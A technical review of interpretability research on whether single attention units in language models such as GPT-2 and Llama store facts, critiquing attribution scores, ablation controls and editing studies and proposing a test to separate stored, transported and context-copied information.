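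To explain why they chose the logarithm, they moved from the last position's starting vector to its final vector in 60 equal steps and computed the answer's probability at each step. The log probability rose almost linearly over the first 40 steps and more slowly after that, while the probability itself rose mainly over the last 20. A score that uses plain probability therefore favours the last layers. In Llama-7B, the plain-probability score picked feed-forward neurons from layers 23 to 31, whereas the logarithmic score also picked them from layer 17 onwards.

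The score measures only a unit's direct push towards the answer, because it treats the stream in the middle of the model as if it were the final vector. A unit that writes something a later layer needs to produce the answer can therefore be essential and still score close to zero.

### The comparison with seven other scores

Yu and Ananiadou compared their score with seven alternatives. For each sentence, they used each score to pick the ten highest-ranked feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' weights to zero and ran the model again. Removing the neurons picked with a better score should do more harm to the model's prediction of the correct answer.

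| Score used to pick ten feed-forward neurons | Probability of the answer, GPT-2 Large (%) | Probability of the answer, Llama-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 7.1 | 21.5 |
| Log-probability increase | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Log probability from the neuron's output alone | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Probability increase | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| Coefficient size divided by the answer's rank in the vocabulary projection | 4.0 | 13.0 |
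| Answer's rank in the vocabulary projection | 5.8 | 18.1 |
| Length of the writing vector | 7.1 | 21.3 |
| Coefficient size times length of the writing vector | 8.1 | 22.6 |
| Coefficient size | 8.6 | 22.9 |

The log-probability increase ranked first in both models, with the next two scores close behind. Removing the neurons with the largest coefficients slightly raised the probability of the correct answer. A strongly active neuron may be promoting a competing word, so a useful score must account for which words the neuron promotes.

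This comparison covered only feed-forward neurons. Yu and Ananiadou then applied the score that did best to attention units without a similar test, so the paper doesn't show that it also ranks those best. If the result carries over, it would be evidence against ranking attention units by their coefficients alone, as *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* does.

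The seven alternatives also do not include gradient-based scores, such as the one Dai and colleagues used for knowledge neurons, or direct causal tests of single neurons. Yu and Ananiadou list these omissions as a limitation.

### Finding the earlier neurons that drive a unit

Yu and Ananiadou's second score finds what they call "query neurons", the earlier neurons that drive a later unit. They call the units and neurons that directly promote the answer "value neurons".

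For attention units, the score follows from the formula for the coefficient, $c_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)$. Each stream vector $\mathbf{x}_j$ is a sum of everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. If neuron $n$ has the coefficient $m_{nj}$ and the writing vector $\mathbf{w}_n$, its share of $c_{ik}$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, m_{nj}\,(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{w}_n).$$

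In the two-unit head from the previous section, the "Rome" unit had the reading vector (1, −1) and a coefficient of 0.5. Suppose one earlier neuron wrote all of the first token's vector, (1, 0), and another wrote all of the second token's, (0, 1). Their shares of the coefficient are 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25, which add up to 0.5.

This score has a firmer basis for attention units than for feed-forward neurons. A feed-forward neuron passes the dot product through an activation function, and Yu and Ananiadou must assume that this rarely changes the ranking of the drivers. An attention unit has no such function, so the shares add up exactly as long as the attention weights and the rescaling of the vectors stay fixed. But the weights depend on the outputs of earlier neurons, so the score omits a neuron's contribution to making the head attend to the right word.

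The top drivers of the attention units were mostly neurons in early and middle feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 Large, the first feed-forward layer ranked highest for all six kinds of answer. The feed-forward neurons that promote the answer directly got much of their input from middle and later attention layers. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that information passes from early feed-forward neurons to deep attention units and then to deep feed-forward neurons.

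### Reading a unit as words

Only one of the components that Yu and Ananiadou print as word lists is an attention unit, unit 70 of head 12 in layer 23 of Llama-7B. Projecting its writing vector onto the vocabulary gives "German", "Greek", "Netherlands", "Dutch", "Germany", "Greece", "Holland" and "Norwegian". This mix of languages and countries fits the head, which ranked first in Llama-7B for languages, capitals and countries.

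They report that most of the high-scoring units and neurons project to words related to the answer, but they don't give a count for attention units. They also don't compare the results with a baseline of random vectors. Geva and colleagues' annotators found themes in random vectors too, so a few clean lists are weak evidence. The scoring itself selects for such lists, because it rewards units that raise the probability of a word such as "German". A high-scoring unit on a question about Germany is therefore likely to have German-related words near the top of its list.

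A word list also describes only what the unit writes, and only for positive coefficients. It doesn't show which inputs make the coefficient large. Geva and colleagues had collected the passages that most strongly activate feed-forward neurons, but Yu and Ananiadou did not do this for their units. The earlier neurons that drive the units were harder to interpret. One from the first feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Large projects to "Lion", "Bull", "Liver", "riot" and "Gladiator", and Yu and Ananiadou found only a few such neurons related to the final answer.

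### Switching off whole heads

Yu and Ananiadou summed the scores for each head and removed the top 1% of heads for each kind of answer (7 heads in GPT-2 Large and 10 in Llama-7B). The probability of the correct answer fell by an average of 53.3% in GPT-2 Large and 48.2% in Llama-7B. For unrelated kinds of answer, it fell by only 9.5% and 8.7%.

Comparing related and unrelated answers is a good control, because general damage to the model would have lowered the probability of all six kinds of answer about equally. The heads are specialised by broad subject. In Llama-7B, removing the top heads lowered the probability of their own kind of answer by 42% for languages, 50% for capitals and 58% for countries. Removing the heads for one of these three kinds lowered the probability of the other two by 33% to 61%. Removing the heads for months or colours had little or no effect on the three geographical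 kinds, and vice versa, with falls of 0% to 21%.

This is evidence about heads. Removing a head removes all 128 of its units together, so the result doesn't depend on how a researcher splits the head into rows and columns. Evidence for the units has to come from removing units without removing the whole head.

### Switching off units

For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou removed the 200 attention units and 100 feed-forward neurons with the highest scores for the correct answer. The probability of that answer fell by 99.2% in GPT-2 Large and by 99.6% in Llama-7B. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct answer always ranks first and close to 0 when it ranks very low, fell by more than 96% in both models. Removing 300 random units and neurons lowered the probability by 0.14%.

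In a similar test on the earlier neurons, removing the 1,000 top-scoring drivers lowered the probability by 95% in both models, while removing 1,000 random neurons lowered it by 1.1%. All of these drivers were feed-forward neurons in the shallower layers.

In newer models with grouped-query attention, zeroing a row of a shared value matrix would remove several units at once. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) avoids this by zeroing one coordinate of a single head's attention-weighted average of the value vectors, before the output matrix multiplies it.

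The falls of over 99% look decisive, but they support less than they seem to about attention units.

**The effect of the attention units alone is unknown.** The main text and the appendix report results only for removing the 200 attention units and 100 feed-forward neurons together, though the appendix gives somewhat lower averages, 98.7% and 97.1%. The feed-forward neurons could account for most of the fall. In the comparison of scores, removing ten of them cut the answer's probability in Llama-7B from 21.5% to 9.2%, a fall of 57%, and the joint test removed 100.

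**The scores largely cancel.** The table gives the sums of the scores in Llama-7B.

| | Languages | Capitals | Countries | Colours | Numbers | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention units | 6.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 |
| Attention units with positive scores | 30.5 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 32.0 | 24.8 | 29.2 |
| Top 200 attention units | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| All feed-forward neurons | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |
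| Feed-forward neurons with positive scores | 77.4 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 90.6 | 71.6 | 69.1 |
| Top 100 feed-forward neurons | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

For languages, the attention units with positive scores sum to 30.5 and the total is 6.7, so the units with negative scores must sum to −23.8. The top 200 units supply 5.0 of the 30.5 positive points, about a sixth. Yu and Ananiadou point out that these 200 have about the same sum as all units together, but this is only because the other positive units and the negative ones nearly cancel. Cancellation is even stronger among feed-forward neurons, where 77.4 points of positive scores leave a total of 2.5. The problem is therefore not specific to attention units, but it makes it hard to attribute the answer to a few of them.

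Cancellation also helps to explain the size of the ablation effect, because removing the 200 most positive terms leaves the negative ones in place. If the scores added up exactly, losing 5.0 points would multiply the answer's probability by $e^{-5}$, a fall of 99.3% from attention units alone. The scores don't add up exactly, so this is a rough estimate. But if the heads' outputs were split into some other set of positive and negative pieces, removing the most positive ones could also be expected to make the probability collapse. The ablation confirms that the score predicts the effect of removal, but showing that these particular units are special would require a comparison with units from rotated coordinates, which a later section covers.

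**The selection uses the answer.** The score needs the correct token, and Yu and Ananiadou choose a new set of units for each sentence. If a fact were stored in fixed units, those units should reappear whenever a question asks for it. Dai and colleagues tested for this in BERT by keeping only the knowledge neurons that recurred across different phrasings of a fact. Yu and Ananiadou made a looser check, counting the value neurons (attention units and feed-forward neurons together) that ranked in the top 300 for more than half of the sentences of one kind. On average there were 83 in GPT-2 Large and 42 in Llama-7B, with 13 for language questions in Llama-7B. Low overlap doesn't disprove storage, because different questions ask for different facts. But without paraphrases of the same question, the experiment can't distinguish units that store a fact from units that happened to push towards the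 answer in that sentence.

**Random units are a weak control.** The average attention unit in Llama-7B scores about 0.00005 on a language question, so 200 random units should contribute about 0.01 points together. Almost any selection method would beat that. A stronger control would use units with equally large coefficients, or units that score highly for a different answer. Yu and Ananiadou also didn't repeat the unrelated-answers control from the head experiment, so general damage to the model remains a possible explanation for the unit ablation results. This concern is greatest for the 1,000 drivers in GPT-2 Large, because the top driver for every kind of answer is the first feed-forward layer, which feeds everything after it.

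### What later work adds

Papers that cite the definition often do little with the attention units. In *NEAT*, Kavuri and colleagues searched only the feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 Large. To find neurons for a broad concept without scoring every sentence separately, they averaged the model's final-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments and fed this "concept vector" into the model. They then switched off each neuron in turn and measured how much the log probabilities of hate-related words changed. With $n$ neurons and $m$ example sentences, this takes about $n$ runs, compared with $n \times m$ for sentence-by-sentence ablation.

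They then removed the top ten neurons and tested the model on ten hateful sentences. The correct last word of each sentence fell to between about 10,600th and 19,000th place in a vocabulary of 50,257. The drop is so large that the model may have lost its ability to predict text of any sort, and Kavuri and colleagues did not test these neurons on ordinary sentences. Selecting neurons per sentence raises the same doubt. The team used a version of Yu and Ananiadou's score to pick ten neurons from one sentence, and removing these pushed the probability of the right word below one in a million both in that sentence and in a different one.

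Their gender experiment is more convincing because it has a built-in contrast. They asked the model to predict the gender of people described in short biographies. Removing one "female" neuron cut its accuracy on women from 95.1% to 13.9%, while its accuracy on men stayed at 97.6%. None of this involves an attention unit, but *NEAT* contributes a better experimental design for attention, which uses concepts instead of single sentences and a contrasting group as the control.

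Tan and colleagues used attention units together with feed-forward neurons when they tried to transfer knowledge between Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-7B.

1. They ran the larger model on an example and scored every unit and neuron by the log-probability increase for the last useful token of the answer.
2. They kept the 32 highest-scoring of its 40 layers, since the smaller model has 32.
3. In each of these layers they kept the 4,096 highest-scoring attention units out of 5,120 and the 11,008 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons out of 13,824.
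4. A small auxiliary network, which they trained on fewer than 100 examples, shortened the vectors to fit the smaller model. They added the result to the smaller model's weights.

On a set of school-level maths problems, the smaller model's score rose from 16.07 to 20.47, almost the same as the larger model's 20.55. On a general-knowledge test it rose from 44.20 to 44.40, and on two programming tests it gained about half a point each. Copying from a 13B model that specialises in code did not raise the smaller model's score on one of the programming tests, even though the code model scored 56.71 on it. The smaller model scored 14.05 before the transfer and 14.02 after. The gains were unstable, and finding a good result took several attempts.

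Tan and colleagues didn't transfer attention units on their own, so the maths gain could come entirely from the feed-forward neurons. They also kept about 80% of the units in each chosen layer, so the score excluded few of them. Their selection step ranks units across the whole layer and doesn't keep the units of one head together. A unit's coefficient depends on its head's attention weights, so a unit that moves to a head with different weights will read different tokens. When they compared the internal activity of the two models, they found low similarity overall and the lowest in the attention layers. This is consistent with single attention units having no stable counterpart in another model, although differences between the models could also explain it.

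Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, used the same definition and scores to edit facts that a model needs in the middle of a chain of reasoning. For example, to answer which country Mark Trumbo's sport comes from, the model first has to recall the sport. They tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B. In GPT-J, attention layers 7, 26 and 27 scored in the top nine for all eight kinds of fact they examined. They took this to mean that attention holds general abilities, so they left every head unchanged and edited only feed-forward layers. The inference is shaky, because a layer has many heads and different heads in the same layer could serve different subjects, as Yu and Ananiadou's head ablations suggest.

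Their edits worked better than earlier methods. After editing, GPT-J answered 46.45% of the multi-step questions correctly, against 37.01% with the feed-forward editing method on which *ACE* builds, and Qwen3-8B answered 58.24% against 20.78%. *ACE* also includes two tests that would be worth repeating on attention units:

- Yang and colleagues checked the intermediate step in the account of driving neurons. Removing the 100 top drivers from each of two middle layers of GPT-J lowered its performance by 46.2% and 61.9%. In the three layers that follow, the number of active value neurons fell from 28, 16 and 33 to 6, 4 and 7, while other value neurons barely changed.
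- They used a much stronger control than random neurons. On the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", removing 27 neurons whose word lists included the right answer cut accuracy to 3.2%. Removing 27 neurons that had equally high scores but no readable connection to the answer left it at 59.4%.

The second test, which covers a single prompt, suggests that a neuron's word list contains information that its score does not, at least in feed-forward layers.

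### Editing attention directly

Most methods for editing facts change feed-forward weights. Two recent papers work on attention instead, or as well, though neither picks out single units.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, applied the log-probability-increase score to whole attention and feed-forward layers, before and after an edit. They tested GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B with four editing methods, three that change the model's weights and one that puts the new fact in the prompt. In successful edits, middle and later attention layers contributed most of the increase in support for the new answer, while attention and feed-forward layers together suppressed the old one.

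The weight-editing methods had changed only feed-forward weights (in ROME's case, at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL). The attention layers still had their original weights, and they scored higher because their inputs had changed. A high score therefore shows where support for an answer enters the final prediction, but the cause may lie in a different component.

Cao and colleagues then used the finding to steer the models. They collected a layer's activity on prompts for the old and the new answer, learned a linear map from one to the other, and applied the map as the model ran, without changing its weights. In GPT-2 XL, steering the attention outputs of layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98.3% of 120 edits, compared with 3.3% for the feed-forward outputs of the same layers. In Llama-2-7B, the rates were 94.2% and 0%. Steering the attention output of a single layer failed at every layer they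 tried in GPT-2 XL, so the effect needs many layers at once. The method changes a layer's whole output vector, so the results support intervening on attention but are not evidence for or against individual units.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, edit the output matrix of attention layers together with the feed-forward layers. They treat the output matrix $W_O$ as an associative memory, which is a matrix that should return a certain output vector (the value) for a certain input vector (the key). For an attention layer, the key is the list of coefficients of all the units in the layer, and the value is what the layer writes to the stream. If the columns of $K_1$ are the keys for the new facts, those of $V_1$ are the outputs the editor wants, and those of $K_0$ are keys for a large sample of facts to preserve, the change to the matrix is

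$$\Delta = (V_1 - W_O K_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,\big(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

The bracket on the left is the error the edit must correct, and the inverse on the right limits how much the edit disturbs existing facts. Each column of $\Delta$ changes one unit's writing vector, so the edit generally changes all the writing vectors in the layer a little, without identifying which units hold the fact. Liu and colleagues report that editing both kinds of layer works better than existing methods, and they divide the size of the update between the two according to how much each contributes to recall.

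They measured that contribution by causal tracing, which adds noise to the input, restores one component's original output and checks how far the right answer recovers. In Qwen2.5-7B, attention mattered most in roughly the first five layers, at the tokens that name the subject of the fact. The two studies that found the important attention layers in the middle and later parts of the model used a different measure. Causal tracing lets all later layers respond to the restored output, so an early layer's score includes the effect of information that other layers use. The log-probability score counts only a layer's direct contribution towards the answer at the last position. Someone editing a model could therefore choose different layers depending on the measure they use.

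## Telling stored facts from copied information

The scores and ablations in the previous section measure how strongly a unit pushes the model towards an answer. They don't show where the answer came from, and a unit can promote "Paris" without holding any fact about France. Papers that describe attention as a memory use the word in three senses. For the prompt "The capital of France is", they are:

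- Storage: the head's value and output matrices link France to Paris. The vector at "France" contains nothing about Paris until the head adds it.
- Transport: an earlier layer has already written "Paris" into the vector at "France", and the head carries it to the last position. The same head would carry "Rome" if the earlier layer had written that.
- Context lookup: the text itself gives the answer, perhaps in an earlier sentence, and the head finds it there. The memory is the set of keys and values that the model computes from this text, so it disappears when the text changes.

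A small example shows why stored facts and copied information are hard to tell apart. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, one that marks France and one that stands for "Paris". A storage unit has the reading vector (1, 0) and the writing vector (0, 1). A transport unit has (0, 1) for both vectors. The head gives the attended token a weight of one.

| Vector at the attended token | Storage unit adds | Transport unit adds |
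|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): France, before earlier layers add anything | (0, 1) | nothing |
| (1, 1): France, after an earlier layer adds "Paris" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1): another word that carries "Paris" | nothing | (0, 1) |

On the middle row, both units have the same coefficient and output, so their log-probability scores and the effects of removing them are identical. Their word lists are also identical, because vocabulary projection uses only the writing vector. The units differ only on the other two rows. Context lookup can use exactly the same weights as transport, with the head attending to a mention of Paris in the text.

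### The OV matrix as a table of tokens

Storage is easiest to see in a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward layers, because no earlier layer can have supplied the answer. For such models, Elhage and colleagues turn the OV matrix into a table with one column for each token the head might attend to and one row for each token it might promote. If $\mathbf{x}_s$ is the starting vector of the attended token $s$ and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the word matrix's row for token $t$, the entry is

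$$T_{ts} = \mathbf{e}_t \cdot W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_s = \sum_k (\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_k)(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_s).$$

Each entry in the table shows how much the head raises the score of token $t$ when it puts all its attention on token $s$. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries.

A second table, from the query and key matrices, gives the tokens that each position tends to attend to. Together, the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that the pair makes more likely. In one example, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The letters "nes" need not appear in the text, so the weights must store this association.

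However, these heads mostly copy, which means they raise the score of whichever token they attend to. A copying head has learned a general rule, and the particular words it writes come from the text. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is an input that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the token table, a positive eigenvalue means that a group of tokens raises its own scores when the head attends to it. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in 10 of the 12 heads they examined the eigenvalues were largely positive. This is good evidence of copying, though not proof, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

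Even where the table holds a fact, it holds it crudely. A head that promotes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also promotes "keep … in bay", as the first section described. The reason is that the head represents a relation between three tokens $a$ (attended), $b$ (current) and $c$ (next) as a product,

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c),$$

in which no factor depends on both $b$ and $c$. A head that stores France → Paris therefore promotes "Paris" whenever it attends to "France", even if the question is about France's currency.

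Larger models show the same behaviour. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "subject heads" that attend to the subject of a sentence and extract the same attributes whatever the question is. On the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head promotes "basketball". Other heads promote many attributes of the kind the question asks for, with little preference for the correct one. Both groups promote the correct answer, so their sum favours it even when no single head does.

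A single value-output unit is even more limited. Its term in the table is the product of one number that depends on the attended token and another that depends on the promoted token, so every attended token gets the same ranking of words or its reverse. A unit can rank "Paris" first for France and "Rome" first for Italy by giving the two countries coefficients of opposite sign, but it can't also rank "Madrid" first for Spain. A head therefore needs several units to store a list of capitals.

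### When the text is the memory

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes the clearest case of context lookup. If a text contains A followed by B and A then appears again, induction heads predict B. They depend on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the token after it, so the vector at B records that A came before. When A reappears, the induction head uses this record to attend to B and copy it. Because B comes from the context and not from the training data, this works even for pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training.

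Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, compare attention with human memory. In their account, the query is a cue, the keys are an index and the values hold the content. To test this in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, they paired prompts of equal length with different correct answers, then ran each model on one prompt with keys or values from the other.

- With the other prompt's values, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50% of cases (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5).
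- With its keys and values together, they did so in 100% of cases.
- With its keys alone, they rarely gave the other answer. Accuracy on the original question fell to about 30–40%, which Dinh and colleagues compare to forgetting.

They conclude that values store the content. But the values in this experiment are vectors that the model computed from a particular prompt, using the same value matrix in both runs. The content that changed the answers must have come from the other prompt's stream vectors. We would expect this result from transport and context lookup, and it can't show whether the value matrix stores associations of its own.

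Dinh and colleagues also looked for single coordinates that respond to keywords. They took passages from well-known books that each model could continue word for word, had GPT-4o list each book's keywords, and ranked coordinates by their average value on those words. In every model, one coordinate ranked far above the rest across the books. In all but the two Llama 2 models, setting the keywords' keys to zero in a few chosen heads also harmed recall of the passages more than zeroing the keys of random words.

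These coordinates belong to the key matrix. Like the query neurons described earlier, they have no writing vector, so they can't hold what a head writes. The ranking also lacks a comparison with ordinary words, so a coordinate with large values for every word would rank highly. A coordinate that responds to the keywords of many different books is unlikely to be where the model stores any one of them.

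### What attention contributes when a model recalls a fact

When the text does not give a fact, the question is whether attention stores the fact or moves it from elsewhere in the model. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall facts, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple).

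Geva and colleagues first looked at the vector at the last token of the subject. In the middle and upper layers, nearly half of its 50 top-scoring words were related to the subject. For "Iron Man", they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". To find where these words came from, they set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that position. In GPT-2 XL, removing early feed-forward layers cut the share of related words by about 88%, while removing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Early feed-forward layers therefore collect most of the information about the subject before the upper attention layers read it.

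The upper attention layers then extract the answer. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top-scoring word in some attention layer's output at the last position, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers.

Whether this extraction is transport or storage is less clear. The results point both ways:

- Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, and the attention layer moved it to first place. The heads therefore do more than pass on the vector's strongest content. However, 1,000th out of 50,000 words is still in the top 2%, and the vector could also hold the answer in a direction that vocabulary projection misses.
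- When the attention layers read the subject's vector from an early layer, the answer came out less often, by up to 50%. Transport predicts a fall like this. But the early vector may also fail to identify the subject, since "Beats Music" only makes sense once the model has combined its tokens, and a head that stores the fact needs to know the subject as well.
- For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head whose token table listed the answer among the top ten words for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these associations were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper layers, and the heads that turned up most often held hundreds of them.

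Geva and colleagues take the token tables as evidence that attention weights encode facts, but by their figures the method finds no entry encoding the fact for 60% to 70% of the extractions. In those cases, the heads may have copied the answer, or they may store an association between the answer and the collected information rather than the bare tokens.

Liu and colleagues go further and describe the early attention layers of Qwen2.5-7B as a store of knowledge, based on the causal tracing in the previous section. But restoring a layer's output would help just as much if the layer had only carried the information, so the experiment doesn't show that the layer stores it.

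Heads can also help with a prediction without storing or copying the answer. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied feed-forward neurons that promote one particular word, and searched for the attention heads that activate them. One head in GPT-2 Large activated a neuron for "as" in phrases such as "as early as", but not in "such as". The head responds to the context, and the neuron's writing vector holds the word. Not every head is so easy to describe. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then use the description to predict the head's activity on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, where guessing would give 0.5.

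### Reading facts from a head's weights

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) computed token tables for all heads of six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. They used lists of word pairs to score each head on 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. The score is the share of pairs for which the second word is among the head's top entries for the first (usually the top 10, or the top 25 in the Llama models). They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

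The method doesn't run the model, so its results were checked against what the heads output when the model runs. On prompts such as "This is a document about France", the correlation between the two in Llama-3.1 8B was 0.85 for country to capital. It was weaker for some other relations, at 0.45 for the location of a work and 0.36 for a word's last letter.

They then removed the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 in most models. The table gives some results for Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The last two columns show its accuracy on tasks that depend on other relations.

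| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks before | Other tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Copying a name | 100% | 24% | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% | 88% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

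The model completely lost the ability to name capitals but did as well as before on other tasks. Together with the token tables, this is the best evidence that large models store facts in their attention value and output matrices, because the table entry for France is computed from the token's starting vector, before any layer has added to it.

The evidence is still not conclusive, because starting vectors already contain some facts. When Geva and colleagues projected the starting vectors of a subject's tokens onto the vocabulary, about 19% of the best token's top 50 words were related to the subject in GPT-2 XL, and 29% in GPT-J. If the starting vector for "France" resembles the one for "Paris", a head that promotes anything similar to what it attends to could have "Paris" in its top ten without storing the pair. The removal experiment can't rule this out, since heads that only carry the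 answer are just as necessary as heads that store it.

Elhelo and Geva's results are also evidence against facts being stored in single units. Many heads implement the same relation to different degrees, and many implement several relations. In the Llama-3.1 models, which use grouped-query attention, heads in the same group often implement the same relation or suppress its correct word. These heads share a value matrix, so part of what looks like a property of one head may come from input-reading vectors it shares with the rest of its group.

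### Training the two kinds of layer separately

Another way to find out where a model stores what it memorizes is to keep part of it from learning. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama-style models in which some weights kept their random starting values. In the most restricted version, the attention weights were a fixed random matrix that didn't depend on the text.

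Each kind of memory had its own task. For memorisation, the model had to learn 262,144 random pairs of a key and a number between 1 and 512. For context lookup, each text listed up to 30 pairs, and the model had to give the partner of one of the keys.

| Model | Weights that could learn (memorisation task) | Memorised pairs | Context lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 790,400 | 100% | 100% |
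| Feed-forward layers frozen | 394,880 | 19% | 100% |
| Query and key matrices frozen | 724,352 | 69% | 97% |
| Random fixed attention weights | 724,736 | 67% | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward layers destroyed most of the memorisation and left context lookup intact. Fixing the attention weights did nearly the opposite. With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model still scored 19% on memorisation, far above the 0.2% expected from guessing, so the attention layers and token vectors can store associations when nothing else can. They do so inefficiently, storing 1.13 bits per trainable weight compared with 2.98 for the full model.

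The experiment does not show how much value-output units contribute to storage, because the value matrices could learn in every version that Dong and colleagues trained. Training a model with frozen value and output matrices and trainable feed-forward layers would show how much storage is lost when those matrices cannot learn.

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained a model with one attention layer followed by a feed-forward block to continue random sequences of 100 bits. Halfway through training, they replaced all the sequences with new ones, and by the end the model had forgotten the old set. They then restored the old feed-forward weights and kept the new attention weights. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the old sequences with above-chance accuracy. Because the new attention weights came from a model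 that could no longer recall those sequences, the feed-forward weights must hold at least part of the memory.

The attention layer had learned something more general. A simple classifier could tell 1,000 unseen sequences apart with over 80% accuracy from the attention layer's output, but did much worse from the feed-forward output. The attention layer gives the feed-forward block a usable description of the sequence, which explains why the model learned the second set faster than the first. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the reverse swap, combining the old attention weights with the new feed-forward weights, which would show whether attention holds any of the old sequences. The sequences were also random bits, and storage may divide differently between the two layers for language, which has more structure.

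*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes an experiment in which attention can't store the facts. The attention layer first learns to find the relevant token among distracting ones, on a task that involves no facts. The researchers then freeze it and insert a feed-forward layer that holds a new set of random facts. If the combined model answers correctly, the facts can't be in the attention weights, which were frozen before the facts existed.

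In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) divided the work the same way by hand. Oskin wrote a new association into one spare feed-forward neuron of a model with the GPT-2 Small architecture. This moved the target word from 578th to first place and raised the model's prediction error on other text by 0.25%. To make an edit apply only after a certain word had appeared, Oskin added an attention head that marks that the word has appeared and, two layers higher, a feed-forward neuron that responds to the mark.

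Attention can still store information. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) proves that a single attention layer with $H$ heads of $d_h$ coordinates each, and stream vectors of length $d$, can memorise $Hd_h + d$ associations. With the dimensions of Llama-7B, that is 8,192. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) also finds that capacity grows in proportion to the number of heads. Its proof assigns each head up to $d_h - 1$ examples, nearly one per value-output unit.

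Training doesn't have to produce such a neat arrangement. One toy model had one attention layer, three heads of three coordinates and a vocabulary of five tokens. It learned the next token for every pair of tokens, but training did not divide the pairs among the heads. Depending on the random starting weights, a given answer came mainly from one head or from two heads together, or there was no visible pattern. Training the heads one after another, to force a division, gave worse memorisation than training them together. The model stored the associations, but neither its heads nor their coordinates had a readable structure.

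### A test for a single unit

A unit's coefficient should respond differently to a change in input depending on whether the unit stores a fact, transports information or looks it up in the context. A four-step test of this uses a prompt that states the fact before asking for it, such as "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", and a unit whose writing vector promotes "Paris".

1. Record the unit's coefficient at the last position and split it by attended token into the terms $A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)$. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the output of whole heads in this way.
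2. Hold the attention weights fixed, so that the next two steps change what the unit reads without changing where the head looks.
3. Make a copy of the model and edit its early feed-forward layers so that it gives Rome as the capital of France. Replace the vector that the unit reads at "France" with the one from this copy.
4. Undo step 3. Run the original model on a text that says "Lyon" where the prompt says "Paris", and replace the vector that the unit reads at that word.

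| What the unit does | Coefficient after step 3 | Coefficient after step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Transport | Falls | Stays the same |
| Context lookup | Stays the same | Falls |

A unit can do more than one of these things. Once the attention weights are fixed, the coefficient depends linearly on the vectors, so the size of each fall measures how much that source contributes. However, if the edit in step 3 leaves some of "Paris" in the vector, a transport unit will look partly like storage.

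Researchers already use the necessary tools on whole heads. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), which studies models that process images and text, replaces a head's keys, values or output separately. It uses one set of prompt pairs to test each of 1,152 heads, a second to choose how many to keep and a third to measure the results. Choosing units in the same way would avoid selecting and testing them on the same sentence.

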